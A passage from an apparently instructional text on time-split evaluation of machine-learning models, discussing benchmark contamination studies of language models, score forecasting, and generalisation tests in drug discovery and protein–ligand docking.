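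They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. Models tend to memorise text that occurs many times in their training data. If GPT-4 had memorised problems, it should have done better on the widely copied ones, but only among those from before the cutoff. Roberts and colleagues estimated this effect separately for each side of the cutoff, while controlling for each problem's difficulty rating. The table gives the factor by which the odds of success rose with each unit of the logarithm of the GitHub count, so 1 means no effect:

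| Problems | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | GPT-4 | 1.045 | 1.000 |
| Codeforces | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.025 | 1.014 (not significant) |
| Project Euler | GPT-4 | 1.478 | No problems solved |
| Project Euler | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.277 (not significant) | No problems solved |

This is better evidence of contamination than a drop in the average score, because harder problems would also lower the later scores but wouldn't obviously explain why popularity stopped mattering. The newer problems had less time to spread on GitHub, which could make an effect harder to detect, but the 95% interval for GPT-4 on the later Codeforces problems is narrow, from 0.986 to 1.014.

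The Project Euler evidence is different because the models had to give the final answer, usually a single number, without running a program, although the puzzles are meant to require one. Roberts and colleagues argue that solving any of them this way suggests memorisation.

Other results in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) fit less well with contamination. The models were no better at recalling the titles of widely copied Codeforces problems, and they were worse at recalling those problems' topic tags. The contests had also changed. The median input in the public test cases grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it, which may have made the later problems harder. In a conference talk on the paper, the researchers acknowledged that such shifts are hard to disentangle. They also set a stricter standard, which required the effect of popularity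 to differ significantly before and after the cutoff, and in their closing summary they named only GPT-4 as likely contaminated.

### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 dated problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from the sites LeetCode and AtCoder. The clearest drop in scores was for a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model, from a family released in September 2023. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. Monthly scores are noisy because there are only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, but they are not noisy enough to explain a drop this large.

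Two comparisons make harder problems an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's stated cutoff was April 2023, before any of the problems came out, and its scores did not change drastically from month to month. A sudden rise in difficulty should have lowered its scores too. On AtCoder, all the models' scores were fairly stable, except possibly in May and June. This suggests that the DeepSeek models had trained on LeetCode problems in particular, a possibility that DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged.

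The evidence of contamination is weaker for Mistral's model Codestral. It scored 36.5% on problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the thirteen months, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about ±9 points, so the 8.2-point drop could be due to chance.

### AntiLeakBench

A new contest problem may still resemble an old one. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions about facts that had changed. Wu and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates, for entries such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. The model received a Wikipedia article stating the new fact and had to say which team Messi played for. Wu and colleagues built such questions for changes before and after the models' cutoffs.

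Most of the twelve models scored lower on articles from after their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the pre-cutoff scores, because the models could answer from memory without understanding the article. Some scores began to fall before the cutoff, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training data containing less about recent events.

Their multiple-choice results suggest that outdated memory also contributed to the drop. One wrong option was always the outdated answer, such as Paris Saint-Germain. Over the test period, Mistral Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, a larger change than the fall in correct answers. The model's memory matched the article for older changes but contradicted it for newer ones. The drop therefore reflects both the help that memory gave before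 the cutoff and the harm it did afterwards, and only the help inflated the earlier score.

### Test of Time

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the drop depends on the method of turning source material into questions. They gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions from the papers' theorems, each with one definite answer that took more than five steps to reach. After filtering, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained, spread roughly evenly over the months.

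Eight models from four companies, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, answered the questions. On average, they scored 2.19 percentage points *higher* after their cutoffs (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight improved, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six improved, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

The interval is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if the sixteen results (eight models in two subjects) were independent. The models answered the same questions, so a batch of easy late questions would raise all their scores together. The results still show no sign of a general drop.

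Zhang and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five meaningful terms from each paper's abstract. They did this for 400 of their own papers and for the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark that had also shown no drop on generated questions. Another language model judged the answers:

| Source of the blanks | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change (points) |
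|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath papers | GPT-4o mini | 33.86% | 30.03% | −3.83 |
| RealMath papers | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.14% | 42.89% | −5.25 |
| RealMath papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.07% | 41.53% | −3.54 |
| 400 new papers | o4-mini | 49.70% | 49.00% | −0.70 |
| 400 new papers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.00% | 37.70% | −2.30 |
| 400 new papers | Llama 4 Scout | 34.20% | 32.70% | −1.50 |

All six scores fell, but the three drops on the new papers were small. With about 2,000 blanks, the 95% margin on each would be around ±4 points even if the blanks were independent. The larger drops came from other papers and older models. So for the 1,643-question experiment, the evidence that question type changes the direction of the trend is weaker than the contrast suggests.

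o4-mini reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the algorithm that solves each problem. GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores had dropped after the cutoff on the original problems, but the plotted scores show no clear drop on the reworded versions. On questions about dated news items from Wikipedia, rewording reduced the drop but didn't always remove it. GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99, and GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81. Some drop should remain on the news questions, because a model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, however the question is worded.

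The last experiment used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects the probability a model gives to an answer. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the published training data of OLMo 2 7B and created one fill-in-the-blank question and one generated question about each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. For the generated questions, the figures were 17.5% and 25%.

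This fits the idea that generated questions differ too much from the paper's wording to trigger the model's memory of it. But a fill-in-the-blank question repeats most of the abstract, so its source is likely to rank highly anyway, and a high ranking doesn't show that the model answered correctly. The experiment also can't show how scores change after a cutoff, because all 40 papers were in the training data.

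### What a drop, or no drop, shows

Zhang and colleagues say that a model may be contaminated even if its score doesn't drop after the cutoff. It may have trained on a paper without improving on the questions generated from it, so its score isn't inflated. Training may also have raised its score on the earlier questions while the later ones became easier, which could offset the drop. They suggest that arXiv's rapid growth may have brought in more trivial papers and so easier questions, but they call the rise after the cutoff an open puzzle. They also acknowledge that their budget limited the number of papers and that 40 is a small sample for the influence analysis.

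*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) finds no consistent fall in scores on recent exams and presents this as evidence that leakage is not the main reason for high scores. The result does make it less likely that memorising particular exams raised scores by much, but the same pattern could appear if the recent exams were easier.

A drop in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination, since harder items or outdated knowledge can also cause one. But the drop on LiveCodeBench disappeared when the problems were reworded, which supports contamination as the explanation there. If the later problems had needed harder algorithms, they should have stayed harder after rewording, because the algorithms were the same. The result suggests that training on the original wording had raised the models' scores on the older problems, provided that rewording didn't change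 the difficulty of the older and newer problems by different amounts.

That condition needs checking, because rewording can change scores for other reasons. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on about 20 rewordings of each problem, all with the same correct answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. These last two figures are extremes, because one answer out of about 20 can decide whether a problem counts. Some of the wrong answers on reworded problems may also occur because the model had memorised the original. Still, rewording turned some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong, so a single changed answer is poor evidence of memorisation.

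Items from after the cutoff can serve as a control, because the model can't have memorised their original wording. *AlgoBench* (2026), a programming benchmark that also tests altered versions of its problems, reports that GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. Altering the problems lowered the score by 38.2 points for 2020 and 23.1 points for 2024. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the 23.1 points lost on the 2024 problems, although *AlgoBench* calls the whole loss in each year a contamination gap. Only the extra 15.1 points lost on the 2020 problems are good evidence of memorisation, and only if altering a problem makes it harder by the same amount in both years.

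Models that were not exposed to the test items can serve as the control instead. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that rewording HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the most plausible ending to a text, lowered even unexposed models' scores by about 21 points. They therefore subtracted an unexposed model's drop from each model's drop. Across four benchmarks, 47 public models ranked almost the same on original and reworded items, so memorised wording gave few of them an advantage over the others.

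### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Testing several models on the same items removes differences in difficulty without any rewording, much as a control model does for a backtest. Harder items affect every model, whereas contamination should follow each model's own cutoff. Suppose model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's in December 2025, and they score as follows:

| Items released in | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
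|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (before both cutoffs) | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| 2025 (between the cutoffs) | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 2026 (after both cutoffs) | 52% | 61% | 9 points |

Model B falls by 14 points after its cutoff, from 75% to 61%. Model A had trained on neither year's items, and it still falls by 3 points, from 55% to 52%. So about 3 points of B's drop come from harder items, and the other 11 come from B's exposure to 2025:

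$$(75 - 61) - (55 - 52) = 11.$$

The 2024 items give a second check. Both models could have trained on them, and B's lead is again small. B is therefore slightly better in general, and its lead is much larger only on the year that it alone could have trained on.

The calculation assumes that harder items lower both models' scores by the same amount. This is doubtful when one model is much weaker, since a model that already scores 5% can drop by at most 5 points. The 11 points also include any gain from legitimate knowledge of 2025, such as newer medical guidelines. Zhang and colleagues' eight models have different cutoffs, so their data would allow this comparison, but their main analysis averages each model's change around its own cutoff.

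It can be hard to find exposed and unexposed models of similar ability, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more likely to have trained on the benchmark. For 9 of the 11 benchmarks Xiao and Cheng looked at, all 12 models were recent enough to have trained on the items. A larger collection of 69 models included a few unexposed ones, but they were old and weak. On one benchmark, the estimated effect of exposure was positive or negative depending on how Xiao and Cheng weighted the items. They got a stable, positive estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

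An evaluator with only one model to test can compare earlier and later items of similar difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, groups its 40 tasks into three difficulty levels. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on later easy tasks, but it did better on the later tasks at the other two levels. *FIRE-Bench* finds no consistent advantage for earlier tasks, though with so few tasks in each group it could easily miss one. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes measuring each item's difficulty by the share of older, unexposed models that answer it correctly, then resampling the items so that the earlier and later groups match in difficulty.

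### Detectors that mistake a difference for exposure

Some contamination detectors use a model's token probabilities instead of its scores, but they can also wrongly report contamination when two sets of items differ for other reasons. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such detectors on 25 models, mostly with data known to be in or out of the model's training set. Of the 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct, compared with about half expected from random guessing.

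One detector, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect set with a reference set that the model is known not to have trained on. It combines several measures of how familiar each text is to the model, including how well the model predicts it. If the suspect set is significantly more familiar, the detector classifies it as training data. This worked well when the two sets were random parts of the same collection, with 28 of 32 results correct.

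The detector worked less well on real benchmarks. It wrongly identified the training portions of MMLU, a set of exam questions, and DROP, a reading test, as part of the training data for all three sizes of OLMo 2. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it picked up differences in difficulty, style or construction between these benchmarks' training and test portions. Using pre-cutoff items as the suspect set and post-cutoff items as the reference would risk the same error, because a change in style or subject over time could make the older items look more familiar.

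The other two detectors are designed to avoid the need for a matched reference set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates an artificial one, but when its generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, the generated text was easy to tell apart from real text. With this little data, the method got 12 of 32 results right, compared with 23 when the generator had trained on far more. CoDeC measures whether showing the model other examples from a dataset makes it less confident, which can be a sign of memorisation. It gave similar scores to the portions of a dataset that a model had trained on and the portions it hadn't.

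Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so tuning might improve these results. They conclude that statistical detectors can supplement open records of training data but can't yet replace them.

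## What a score on later data says about other unseen data

A time split gives a score on one set of later items, but developers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model will do as well next year or for another company or country, or whether it generalises out of distribution at all. The score is most informative about next year's performance, though it can be misleading there too.

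### Next year's score

In the web-text study by Thomas and colleagues, the excess loss from training on a different year grew faster when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text. A backward split would therefore tend to understate how quickly a model goes out of date. Excess loss alone doesn't determine next year's score, though. The newer text may also be easier or harder to predict, so a model can go out of date while its scores improve, as with the Yelp reviews.

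A fixed model can score higher or lower on newer data. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on news questions from 2007 to 2020 (StreamingQA) and on matching citations in scientific papers to the right sources (SCIDOCA, 2012 to 2025). Both versions did better on newer news and worse on newer papers. One possible reason for the lower scores on newer papers is that the model must choose among all the sources a paper cites, which is harder when the reference list is longer.

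To find out which past scores best predict the next one, they tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including patents, court cases, software flaws and the paper titles from Wild-Time. (Six of the 19 are Qwen3 models counted a second time with extended reasoning switched on.) For each year or month, they predicted a model's score from its scores on earlier periods only. The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale:

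| Prediction for the next period | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Forecasting with the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by about a third for yearly scores and a fifth for monthly ones. Suppose the water company's model scores 90%, 89%, 88%, 86% and 85% in five successive months, then 84% in the sixth. The five-month average, 87.6%, is 3.6 points too high as a forecast for the sixth month, while the latest score, 85%, is 1 point too high. If a developer reports only a single average for the whole test period, readers can't see the trend that would have improved the forecast.

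A single month's score is noisy, which is probably why smoothing helps more with monthly data. Exponential smoothing updates the forecast $F$ after each new score $S$:

$$F_{t+1} = \alpha S_t + (1-\alpha)F_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Older scores still count, but their weight shrinks with age.

The gains are modest, at about one point on average, but larger where scores change quickly. On LiveCodeBench, using the average of all earlier months to predict the next month's score was off by 15.5 points, while using the latest month alone was off by 8.5. Older scores also give worse forecasts. When Thomas and colleagues grouped related LiveCodeBench models, predictions from a month-old score were off by 8.2 points and those from a year-old score by 18.7.

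Most of the periods in the 12 datasets predate the end of the models' training data, so the main experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model is first tested on data from after its cutoff. If contamination inflated the scores from before the cutoff, even the latest of them would be too high a forecast. For a check on LiveCodeBench, Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's cutoff, both to make the forecast and to test it. The latest score was still a better forecast than the average, with 39% less error. A developer should likewise forecast only from periods later than the model's training data.

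Predicting a score and choosing the best model are different problems. On the Wild-Time paper titles, the average of past scores ranked Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. This happened because the average was dominated by older years, in which Llama had led. With monthly data, the latest score predicted scores more accurately than the average but was worse at picking the best model. Much of its advantage in predicting scores came from months that were easy or hard for every model, and a shift that affects all the models equally doesn't change their order. Once Thomas and colleagues removed the errors that the models shared, the latest score's advantage in monthly forecasts shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and improved the choice of model.

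If the company retrains its model before next year, the old model's time-split score is probably too low a forecast. In one of Thomas and colleagues' experiments, on classifying the causes of software flaws, fine-tuning on the latest year's labelled examples gave next-year accuracy 2.63 points higher than fine-tuning on the same number sampled from all earlier years.

### Drug discovery

Pharmaceutical companies can compare a test score with later results because they keep making and measuring new compounds. Their models predict a compound's properties, such as how strongly it blocks an enzyme, from its chemical structure. Sheridan (2013) compared how well several ways of choosing test compounds estimate the $R^2$ of true prospective prediction, which means predicting compounds before anyone has measured them. $R^2$ here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity.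 Random splits gave too high an estimate, holding out whole classes of compounds gave too low a one, and the time split came closest. Sheridan, Liaw and Tudor later used a time split at the drug company Merck, training on the first 75% of compounds tested and evaluating on the last 25% (*Light Gradient Boosting Machine as a Regression Method for Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationships*, 2021). They used the company's own data partly because public datasets rarely record test dates.

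Chemists design later compounds using results from earlier ones, so the later compounds are neither a random sample nor wholly new. *SIMPD* (2023) examined 138 projects at the drug company Novartis. Later compounds tended to be larger, more polar and harder to make, and in most projects a larger share of them were active. They also resembled one another more than they resembled the earlier compounds. Random splits usually gave higher scores than time splits, and test sets of compounds with few close relatives usually gave lower scores than time splits. In some projects, though, both gave higher scores than the time split, so a split that looks strict can still overestimate performance on later compounds.

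For data without dates, *SIMPD* proposes an algorithm to search for a test set that differs from the training set in the ways later compounds typically differ from earlier ones. On the Novartis projects, scores on these test sets were generally still too high, but they were closer to the time-split scores than scores from random splits were.

Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026) obtained a somewhat different result with 15 Merck datasets in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*. They set aside the compounds that Merck had tested last, then split the earlier ones in fifteen ways to see which internal test best predicted the score on the later compounds. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and measured activity. Holding out whole clusters of similar compounds worked best, with a median overestimate of about 0.02 for the two best methods. The worst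 method, which picks training compounds to cover the full range of structures and activities, overestimated the score by about 0.22.

The study couldn't include a time split among its fifteen methods because the earlier compounds had no individual dates, so it doesn't show that cluster splits are better than time splits. Although the median error was small, even the two best methods were off by more than 0.10 on 7 of the 15 datasets. The study also treats the score on Merck's later compounds as a stand-in for prospective performance, which Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira themselves call a strong assumption.

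### When using the model changes the data

Kearnes (2020) explains in *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective* that this assumption fails because a time split tests a model on compounds that chemists chose without using it. Once a company uses the model to decide what to make next, it will make different compounds, and the old test set will represent them less well. Strictly speaking, a time split estimates how the model would perform if nobody used it to make decisions.

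Using the model to choose which compounds to make could make its predictions less or more accurate than they were in the test. If the company makes only the compounds with the highest predicted activity, it will tend to pick ones whose activity the model overestimates, and the model will look worse than it did in the test. If using the model instead leads chemists towards compounds like those in its training data, its predictions may be more accurate than in the test.

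How much this matters depends on how much the model influences the data collected later. A program that sorts the water company's messages barely changes what customers write, although faster repairs might reduce repeat complaints. A program that chooses every compound a laboratory makes largely determines its own future data. Kearnes proposes using the model in real decisions and comparing the results with those of the existing process, starting both from the same point. This tests the whole process, including the chemists' judgement, but costs far more than a time split. Kearnes still considers time splits a useful check before spending that money.

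Tests on past data can also be too pessimistic. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes how protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2 seemed worse than experimental ones for working out how known drug-like molecules bind. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new molecules, they found similar numbers of equally good ones. The earlier tests measured how well the structures reproduced known binding positions, and this was a poor guide to how useful they were in a search.

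The problem is most serious when people have a reason to defeat the model, as malware writers do. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, trained a detector of misuse prompts on the first month of a ten-month dataset from 2023 and tested it on the rest. The share of misuse prompts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so the result measures ordinary change over time. The detector could miss a much larger share of prompts from people trying to get past this particular detector, and a time split of old conversations can't be used to estimate that share.

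### Another source or population

Between spring and autumn, a water company's customers may start to report different problems, use a new app and write shorter messages. But the company, region, language and probably the clerks who label the messages stay the same. A good score on the autumn messages by a model trained on the spring ones is therefore weak evidence that the model would work for a company in another country, whose customers write differently and whose clerks may define a "leak" differently. A bad score doesn't show that the model would fail there either, because the new app alone may have caused the drop in performance.

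To test a claim about other sources, a developer has to hold out whole sources:

| Claim | What to hold out | What the test still leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| It will work next winter | All messages after a date | Company, region, language, most customers |
| It will work for another water company | All messages from some companies | Period, industry, perhaps language |
| It will work for new customers | All messages from some customers | Company, period, subjects |
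| It will handle a new kind of problem | All messages on some subjects | Company, period, customers |

A detector of misuse prompts can depend heavily on the sources of its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models. For one language model, the classifier's AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each whole dataset in turn. Across four language models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

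Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could get the answer right by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. This shortcut can't explain everything, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. A time split would probably not have exposed the shortcut if the same sources had continued on both sides of the date, because recognising the source would still have worked.

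A time split can miss a weakness that another split reveals, as happened with docking programs, which predict how a small molecule fits into a protein. Many researchers trained these programs on structures from before 2019 and tested them on 363 structures from 2019. *Harmonic Self-Conditioned Flow Matching for Multi-Ligand Docking and Binding Site Design* (2023) points out that only 144 of the 363 involved a protein that was absent from the training data.

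Even a new protein may contain a familiar binding site. Corso, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Confident Steps to New Pockets*, describe two proteins whose sequences are only 22% similar but whose binding sites have nearly the same shape. They therefore grouped the structures by protein domain, the part of the protein where the molecule binds. The roughly 17,000 older structures fell into 487 groups. The 2019 data added only 8 new groups, containing 15 structures in total, so the time split hardly tested new domains.

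Corso and colleagues built a larger test, called DockGen, from domains absent from the older data. The table gives the percentage of predictions that placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position:

| Program | Method | Structures from 2019 | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Learned from structures | 35.0 | 7.1 |
| TANKBind | Learned from structures | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| GNINA | Searches many positions | 22.9 | 14.3 |
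| SMINA | Searches many positions | 18.7 | 7.9 |

The search programs also scored lower on the new domains, so these structures are probably harder. But DiffDock's score fell by about 80% and GNINA's by only 38%, which took DiffDock from well ahead of GNINA to well behind it. Anyone who used time-split scores to choose a program for an unfamiliar protein would probably have chosen the wrong one.

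The time split also understated later progress on new domains. With a larger model and more training data, DiffDock's score rose by 8 points on the 2019 structures, to 43.0%, but by 15.5 points on new domains, to 22.6%.

Holding out a group has its own weakness, because future cases may not be equally unfamiliar. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* (2025) notes that test compounds with new core structures may be more or less like the training data than the compounds a company goes on to make. Sheridan's held-out classes were too hard a test because they were less familiar than future compounds. The intended use should determine which group is held out. A company that will keep working on the same family of compounds has little reason to judge a model by its score on unrelated ones.

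### Combining a date with another boundary

If a model will meet new sources in a later period, the test should include both changes, because their effects may not simply add up. Suppose the water company trains a model on its own messages up to June and tests it on four groups of messages that were not in the training data:

| | Messages up to June | Messages from July |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 92% | 88% |
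| Another company | 84% | 72% |

The later date alone lowers the score by 4 points, and the other company alone lowers it by 8. The score on the other company's later messages is 72%, not the 80% expected if the two effects added up, perhaps because the other company launched a different app in July. It helps to have all four scores, because separate tests by date and by company would have missed the extra 8-point drop, and the combined test alone wouldn't show which change caused the drop.

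Docking researchers made a combined test by keeping only the 2019 structures whose proteins were absent from the training data. *DeltaDock* (2024) reports that this lowered DiffDock's success rate by 18.8 points and TANKBind's by 14.1, while the rates of two search programs fell by only 2.2 and 5.6 points. Filtering also shrinks the test set, which makes the measured success rate less precise. At a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.7 points with 363 structures and ±7.5 with 144. With only the 15 structures from new domains, it would be about ±23 points, too wide to be useful.

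Another design keeps all the later items and groups them by their similarity to the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues did this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026) for four programs that jointly predict the structure of a protein and the molecule bound to it. All 2,600 test structures came out after the programs' training cutoff, but accuracy still depended strongly on similarity to the training data. The researchers concluded that the programs largely memorise binding positions from that data.

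The version of *Runs N' Poses* on the benchmark site Polaris has 2,073 structures in eight groups. According to its Polaris page, 1,169 structures (56%) have a similarity score of 60 or more out of 100, and only 182 (9%) score below 30. An average over all the later structures would therefore mostly reflect familiar cases. Reporting a score for each group lets users look up the score for the level of similarity that matches their own work.

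A training cutoff doesn't stop developers from using later data to choose between versions of a model. A public review of the 2025 preprint *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* pointed out that the developers of AlphaFold 3, one of the four programs in the preprint, had done this with structures from after the training cutoff of 30 September 2021 and before 13 January 2023. Some of these structures may also be in the test set, so the reviewers suggested reporting a score without them.

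### Out-of-distribution generalisation in general

"Out of distribution" covers every distribution other than the one that produced the training data, and a time split tests only one of them. A good score on later data therefore can't show that a model will handle other kinds of unseen data. Verma's fake-news detector, for example, did well on later articles but badly on unfamiliar topics. A clear failure is more informative, because one is enough to refute the claim that a model copes with any change, provided the developer has ruled out harder test items as the cause.

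The size of a shift over time isn't enough to predict how a model will do on other unseen data either. Thomas and colleagues represented each year's web text by its average position in an embedding model's space. Over the years, one collection's average moved about as far as the distance between two different collections in 2013 (DCLM and Nemotron), and half as far as the distance between another two (FineWeb and DCLM). By this measure, text can change as much over time as it does between sources. But two shifts of the same size can go in different directions, so a model that copes with one may fail on the other.

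Tests on several kinds of shift support a broader claim, but only for changes like those tested. A developer can report the test conditions with the score, for example "88% on the same company's messages from the six months after training". Some changes have no precedent in the data. In two of the web collections, the estimated share of AI-written text was flat until ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and then rose sharply. No time split made before then could have tested how well a model would perform after that rise.
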